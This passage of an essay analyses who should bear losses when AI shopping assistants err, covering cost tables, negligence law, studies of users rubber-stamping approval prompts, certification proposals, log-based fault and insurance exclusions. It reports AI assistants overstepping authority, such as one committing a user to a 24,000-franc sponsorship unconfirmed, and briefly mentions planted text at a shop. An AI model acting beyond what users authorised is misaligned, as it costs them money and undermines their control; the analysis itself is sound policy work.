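If the maker and the app both use safeguards, 15 of 100 errors remain, and those errors cost $900. The safeguards cost $1,500, bringing the total to $2,400, the lowest of any combination. If users also reviewed the orders, they would spend $2,500 to prevent another $720 of losses.

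The table shows what happens under different rules if each party does whatever saves it money and nobody makes a side deal.

| Who bears the losses | Who acts | Cost of safeguards | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Users | $2,500 | $1,200 | $3,700 |
| The assistant maker | The maker | $1,000 | $1,800 | $2,800 |
| The app provider | The app | $500 | $3,000 | $3,500 |
| The maker and the app, half each | The maker | $1,000 | $1,800 | $2,800 |
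| Whichever company skipped a worthwhile safeguard, otherwise the user | The maker and the app | $1,500 | $900 | $2,400 |
| A pool that charges every company the same | Nobody | $0 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| A pool that charges less for safeguards | The maker and the app | $1,500 | $900 | $2,400, plus the cost of running the pool |

If a single party must pay for the losses, charging the assistant's maker works best, so the maker is the cheapest cost avoider. But the app's developer then skips a $500 step that would prevent $900 of losses. When several parties can each reduce the harm, one that bears none of the loss will invest too little in preventing it, a problem described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, which draws on the economist Steven Shavell's analysis of accident law.

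Splitting the loss between the maker and the app wouldn't make both safeguards worthwhile here. If the app bore half the loss, it would save only $450 by adding a $500 step. The maker would have to bear at least 48% of the losses and the app at least 56%, or 104% in total.

Negligence law avoids this problem because it does not fix the shares in advance. A company pays for harm only if it caused the harm by skipping a precaution worth its cost. Both companies therefore take their precautions, and 15 users still lose $60 each. The rule is hard to apply in practice because someone has to sue over $60 and the court has to learn numbers that only the companies know.

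A pool with discounts reaches the same result without lawsuits, but it is better than simply charging the maker only if it costs less than $400 to run.

### Bargaining, market power and different numbers

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if people could bargain without cost, they would end up with the same precautions whatever the legal rule. A maker that bears all the losses would pay the app anything between $500 and $900 to add its confirmation step, and the two companies could agree on that because they already have a contract. If shoppers bear the losses, they would gain $1,300 altogether by getting the companies to act instead, but that is 13 cents an order, which is too little for any shopper to negotiate with Apple.

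Market power can also undo a good rule. Suppose the law makes the maker liable, but the maker's developer agreement passes every loss on to the app. The app then adds its confirmation step, the maker may see no reason to pay for its own check, and the total rises from $2,800 to $3,500. A small grocer could not refuse those terms, though an app with a strong position could.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a similar problem between a model provider and the companies that build on its model. In its analysis, if the provider becomes liable for accidents, it raises its fees to cover the cost, and nobody's safety investment or profits change. This result depends on the paper's assumptions, including that accident costs rise in proportion to use, but it suggests that the company the law holds liable may not be the one that ends up paying.

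Which safeguards are worth having can depend on how much a mistake costs. If a mistake costs $5, the total loss is $500, and the cheapest option is for no one to add safeguards. If the maker and the app have both added safeguards, user review becomes worthwhile when a mistake costs more than about $208. So a user might reasonably let an assistant buy groceries unsupervised but insist on reviewing every hotel booking.

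### Do people read what they approve?

The example assumes that careful users catch 80% of errors and that a confirmation step catches 50%. Both figures depend on people reading the prompt, and recent evidence suggests that many don't.

Users of Claude Code, a coding assistant, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work in a practice environment and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

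The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for its automated check, which it later decided to extend to most of its Claude apps. Even so, the result is awkward for Anthropic, because its terms make users responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf.

People did better on everyday tasks in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on each action individually stopped about 60% of the unrequested ones. For a second group, an AI model screened the actions first and passed on all seven unrequested ones, of which participants stopped 54%.

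A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They stopped only 40%. Most had chosen "ask me" instead of "always" or "never", and then said yes when the assistant asked. Of the 31 people whose assistant had to ask about the lounge pass, 19 approved it. Nobody was spending real money, though, and some participants may have just liked the idea of a lounge. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment had ended.

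Better approval prompts seem to help users refuse unsafe requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, but 24% with one that quoted the user's original instruction and briefly explained what the action would do, given the earlier steps. With the more detailed prompt, the typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and participants also refused slightly more of the legitimate requests. A plain log of the same facts lowered approval of unsafe requests to 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from having the information. For groceries, a prompt could read, "You asked for no more than $80. This order costs $214."

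In the grocery example, if users catch only 13.6% of errors, reviewing every order would take $2,500 of effort and save them $816. They would reasonably skip the review, so a rule that makes users pay for errors would result in the full $6,000 loss. A confirmation step that stopped only 13.6% of errors would also no longer be worth adding to the maker's check, so the cheapest arrangement would be to rely on that check alone.

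At Yan's 60%, the confirmation step is easily worth $500, unless the $500 leaves out users' time. Sixteen seconds for each of 10,000 prompts is about 45 hours. It makes more sense for the app or the assistant to ask only when something is unusual, such as a total above the stated limit or a new delivery address.

Asking for approval less often would also reduce the fatigue that leads people to stop reading the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files and found that weak review by users contributed to 105 of them, usually because the user had let the agent act without asking. Many prompts are also hard to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. An assistant that learned from past approvals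 could make matters worse, because repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out.

A court or bank should therefore be cautious about treating a tap on "approve" as proof that the user accepted the risk. Holding users to an approval is reasonable if the prompt showed the fact that mattered, such as the $214 total next to the $80 limit, but much less reasonable if it showed only "Complete order?"

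### Duties for each party

Zhang and Xu (2026) begin *Delegation Rights* by asking who should decide whether an assistant may operate a person's account, the question behind Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. They propose giving account holders the right to let software do what they could do by hand in their accounts. The user could withdraw permission at any time, and the assistant would have no powers that the user lacks.

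Their model has a user, an assistant maker and a platform. It works in stages:

1. Each party invests before knowing what the others will demand. The user sets up tasks, the maker adapts its assistant to the platform, and the platform builds its security. No contract can specify these investments in advance.
2. Working together, the three create a value of V = 10 × u^0.20 × a^0.30 × p^0.25, where u, a and p are the investments of the user, the maker and the platform. The assistant also creates a risk cost for the platform and outsiders, K = 0.15 / (1 + 2a), which falls as the maker invests more.
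3. The parties bargain over V minus K. Each receives its Shapley value, the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join.

The result depends on what happens if bargaining fails. If the platform can shut the assistant out, the user and the maker get nothing from their joint work. Because they expect to bargain from a weak position, they invest less, which economists call the hold-up problem. If the user has an unconditional right to delegate, the user and the maker can continue without the platform's cooperation, so they invest more. But the maker gets only a third of the benefit of any reduction in risk, so it still spends too little on safety.

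Zhang and Xu propose certification, which gives protected access to any assistant that keeps K below a set level and lets the platform refuse all others. In their baseline simulation, total welfare is 8.78 when the platform decides, 8.99 when the user decides and 9.86 with certification, compared with a theoretical best of 10.90. Certification beat both alternatives in 13 of 14 variations. Zhang and Xu chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from any market. The best standard required more investment than the maker would choose on its own, so it might need a subsidy or some relief from liability.

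They then list who should be responsible for what. The last column of the table applies their list to the grocery order.

| Party | Responsible for | In the grocery order |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant maker | Acting outside what the user authorised, unsafe automation under its control, privacy breaches by the assistant, missing logs and misleading claims about compliance | The extra $134 in version A, the neighbour's details in version E, and probably the allergy in version D |
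| Platform, here the shop | Excluding certified assistants arbitrarily, refusing them without logged reasons, and careless login checks or interface security | Possibly version C, if the shop was careless about planted text |
| Account holder | Intentionally authorising a malicious assistant, giving fraudulent instructions, using the assistant unlawfully, and knowingly overriding required warnings | Nothing in any of the five versions |
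| Certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt review, and failing to update its standards after learning of a risk | Possibly version C, if it ignored a known weakness |

This list reverses OpenAI's terms, which make the user responsible for an agent's purchases. It may favor users too much, because it omits ordinary carelessness. Someone who says "get my usual" and never looks at the basket, for example, has not knowingly overridden anything. The list also omits the shop's wrong price in version B, though contract law would still cover that.

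The list rests on a principle close to Calabresi's, that responsibility should fall on the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that the list does not follow from the model. K measures harm to the platform and outsiders, so it leaves out the user's loss from a misread order.

Another problem with certification is deciding who should do it. A platform knows its own systems best, but Amazon, for example, would be judging rivals to its own shopping assistant. Government agencies may move too slowly. Zhang and Xu lean towards independent auditors under public oversight, at least where the platform competes with the assistants it would certify.

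### Reading fault from the log

Zhang and Xu would set out the duties before anything goes wrong, while Yao would work backwards from the interaction log, the timed record of what the user asked and what the assistant did. A court would examine the harmful step by asking four questions. In the case of Sebastian Heyneman, whose assistant committed him to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs at Davos, the answers would be roughly these:

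1. Had the user set an overall goal? Yes, a speaking slot or at least some meetings.
2. Does a chain of logged steps connect that goal to the harmful step? Yes. The assistant contacted people linked to the event, negotiated with a businessman and agreed to a sponsorship as a way in.
3. Was the step within the permissions the user had given? Probably not. He had authorised the assistant to seek access, but not to make a five-figure payment.
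4. Did the assistant cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? Yes, while he was asleep.

Because the steps in the log connect the sponsorship to Heyneman's goal, Yao treats it as an unauthorised means to an authorised goal. As with the courier booking in version E, the company that built or ran the assistant may be liable if it let the software agree to payments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the assistant general authority to sign contracts. If the assistant had bought him a ski chalet, nothing in the log would connect the purchase to his goal, and Yao would treat it as a frolic.

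By the same reasoning, the maker is responsible for the $214 order in version A, since overspending was an unauthorised way of getting the groceries. But the fourth question is too broad for shopping. Yao's high-risk boundaries include anything legally consequential, and every order creates a contract. If the assistant must stop for approval each time, users will again approve prompts without reading them, a danger Yao recognises. Requiring approval only above a set amount would work better for ordinary purchases.

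A more basic objection is that the maker, a likely defendant, often controls the log. Yao responds that courts should count missing, incomplete or self-serving records against the company that controlled the logging, and may shift the burden of proof to it. That rule is needed because *Operational Agency* treats a developer as knowing about any risk that its own system's logs flagged, which on its own would reward a company for recording nothing.

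However, counting missing records against the company creates a privacy problem. Under Yao's rule, Apple's promise not to store personal data from Siri requests could look like a design defect. The better solution is to keep a signed record on the user's own phone. The user can produce it in a dispute, and a user who has deleted it cannot fairly blame the company for its absence.

Even a complete log will not produce exact percentages of fault, and in some US states a small difference can decide the case. A claimant there who is 50% to blame recovers nothing, while one who is 49% to blame recovers 51% of the loss. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* calls such thresholds liability cliffs and tests whether mock jurors adjust their percentages to get around them. Under the EU's product liability rules, injured people can claim the full amount from any liable company, however the companies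 divide it among themselves.

### Who will insure an assistant?

A small company may be unable to pay for the harm its assistant causes. If a start-up has only $50,000, liability for a larger loss won't fully compensate the victim, and the company has little financial reason to prevent losses above that amount. Zhang and Xu suggest that makers of high-risk assistants might have to buy insurance or post a bond before certification. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that the human who created or operates an agent be fully liable at first. Compulsory insurance and deposits would then gradually take over more of the burden, with larger deposits for agents that have poor records.

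Apple and Google could probably bear such losses themselves, but a small competitor would depend on insurance, and many insurers are becoming less willing to cover AI. Most businesses hold a general liability policy, which covers injuries, property damage and some other harms to outsiders. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, according to the law firm Fenwick. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three versions, the broadest of which removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes some privacy claims.

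An exclusion like that could affect a claim over the nut allergy in version D or the neighbour's private details in version E. It matters less in version A, because general liability policies rarely cover purely financial losses. Businesses usually insure against those losses with errors and omissions policies, but another insurer, Berkley, has introduced an "absolute" exclusion in such policies for claims arising from the use or development of AI.

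State regulators approved more than 80% of the requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers to exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, and some exclusions took effect in January, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. In July it was still unclear how many policies contained one. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard exclusions, defended them to Insurance Journal, saying some insurers might otherwise refuse to cover a business at all. Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that by November exclusions were spreading through both general liability and errors and omissions policies, and most clients had not checked their cover.

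Coverage is uncertain too when an insurance policy doesn't mention AI. The policy may cover an assistant's mistake because nothing excludes it, but a September report warned that such silence could lead to disputed claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, thinks broad exclusions could also cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

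HSB, part of the reinsurance group Munich Re, introduced AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026. Cowbell announced a separate policy in November for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). These products weaken the claim that small companies cannot get insurance, but they seem better suited to a grocer that uses an AI agent than to a start-up that sells one to millions of shoppers.

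Insurers could also encourage safer design, as the discounted pool does in the 10,000-order example. Yao suggests lower premiums for assistants that confirm risky actions and keep reliable logs, and higher ones for assistants that can act without limits. Insurers need claims data to set those prices, and so far they have little. Liability insurance also pays only what the insured company legally owes, so if the maker owes the shopper nothing for the extra $134, its insurer won't pay for it either.
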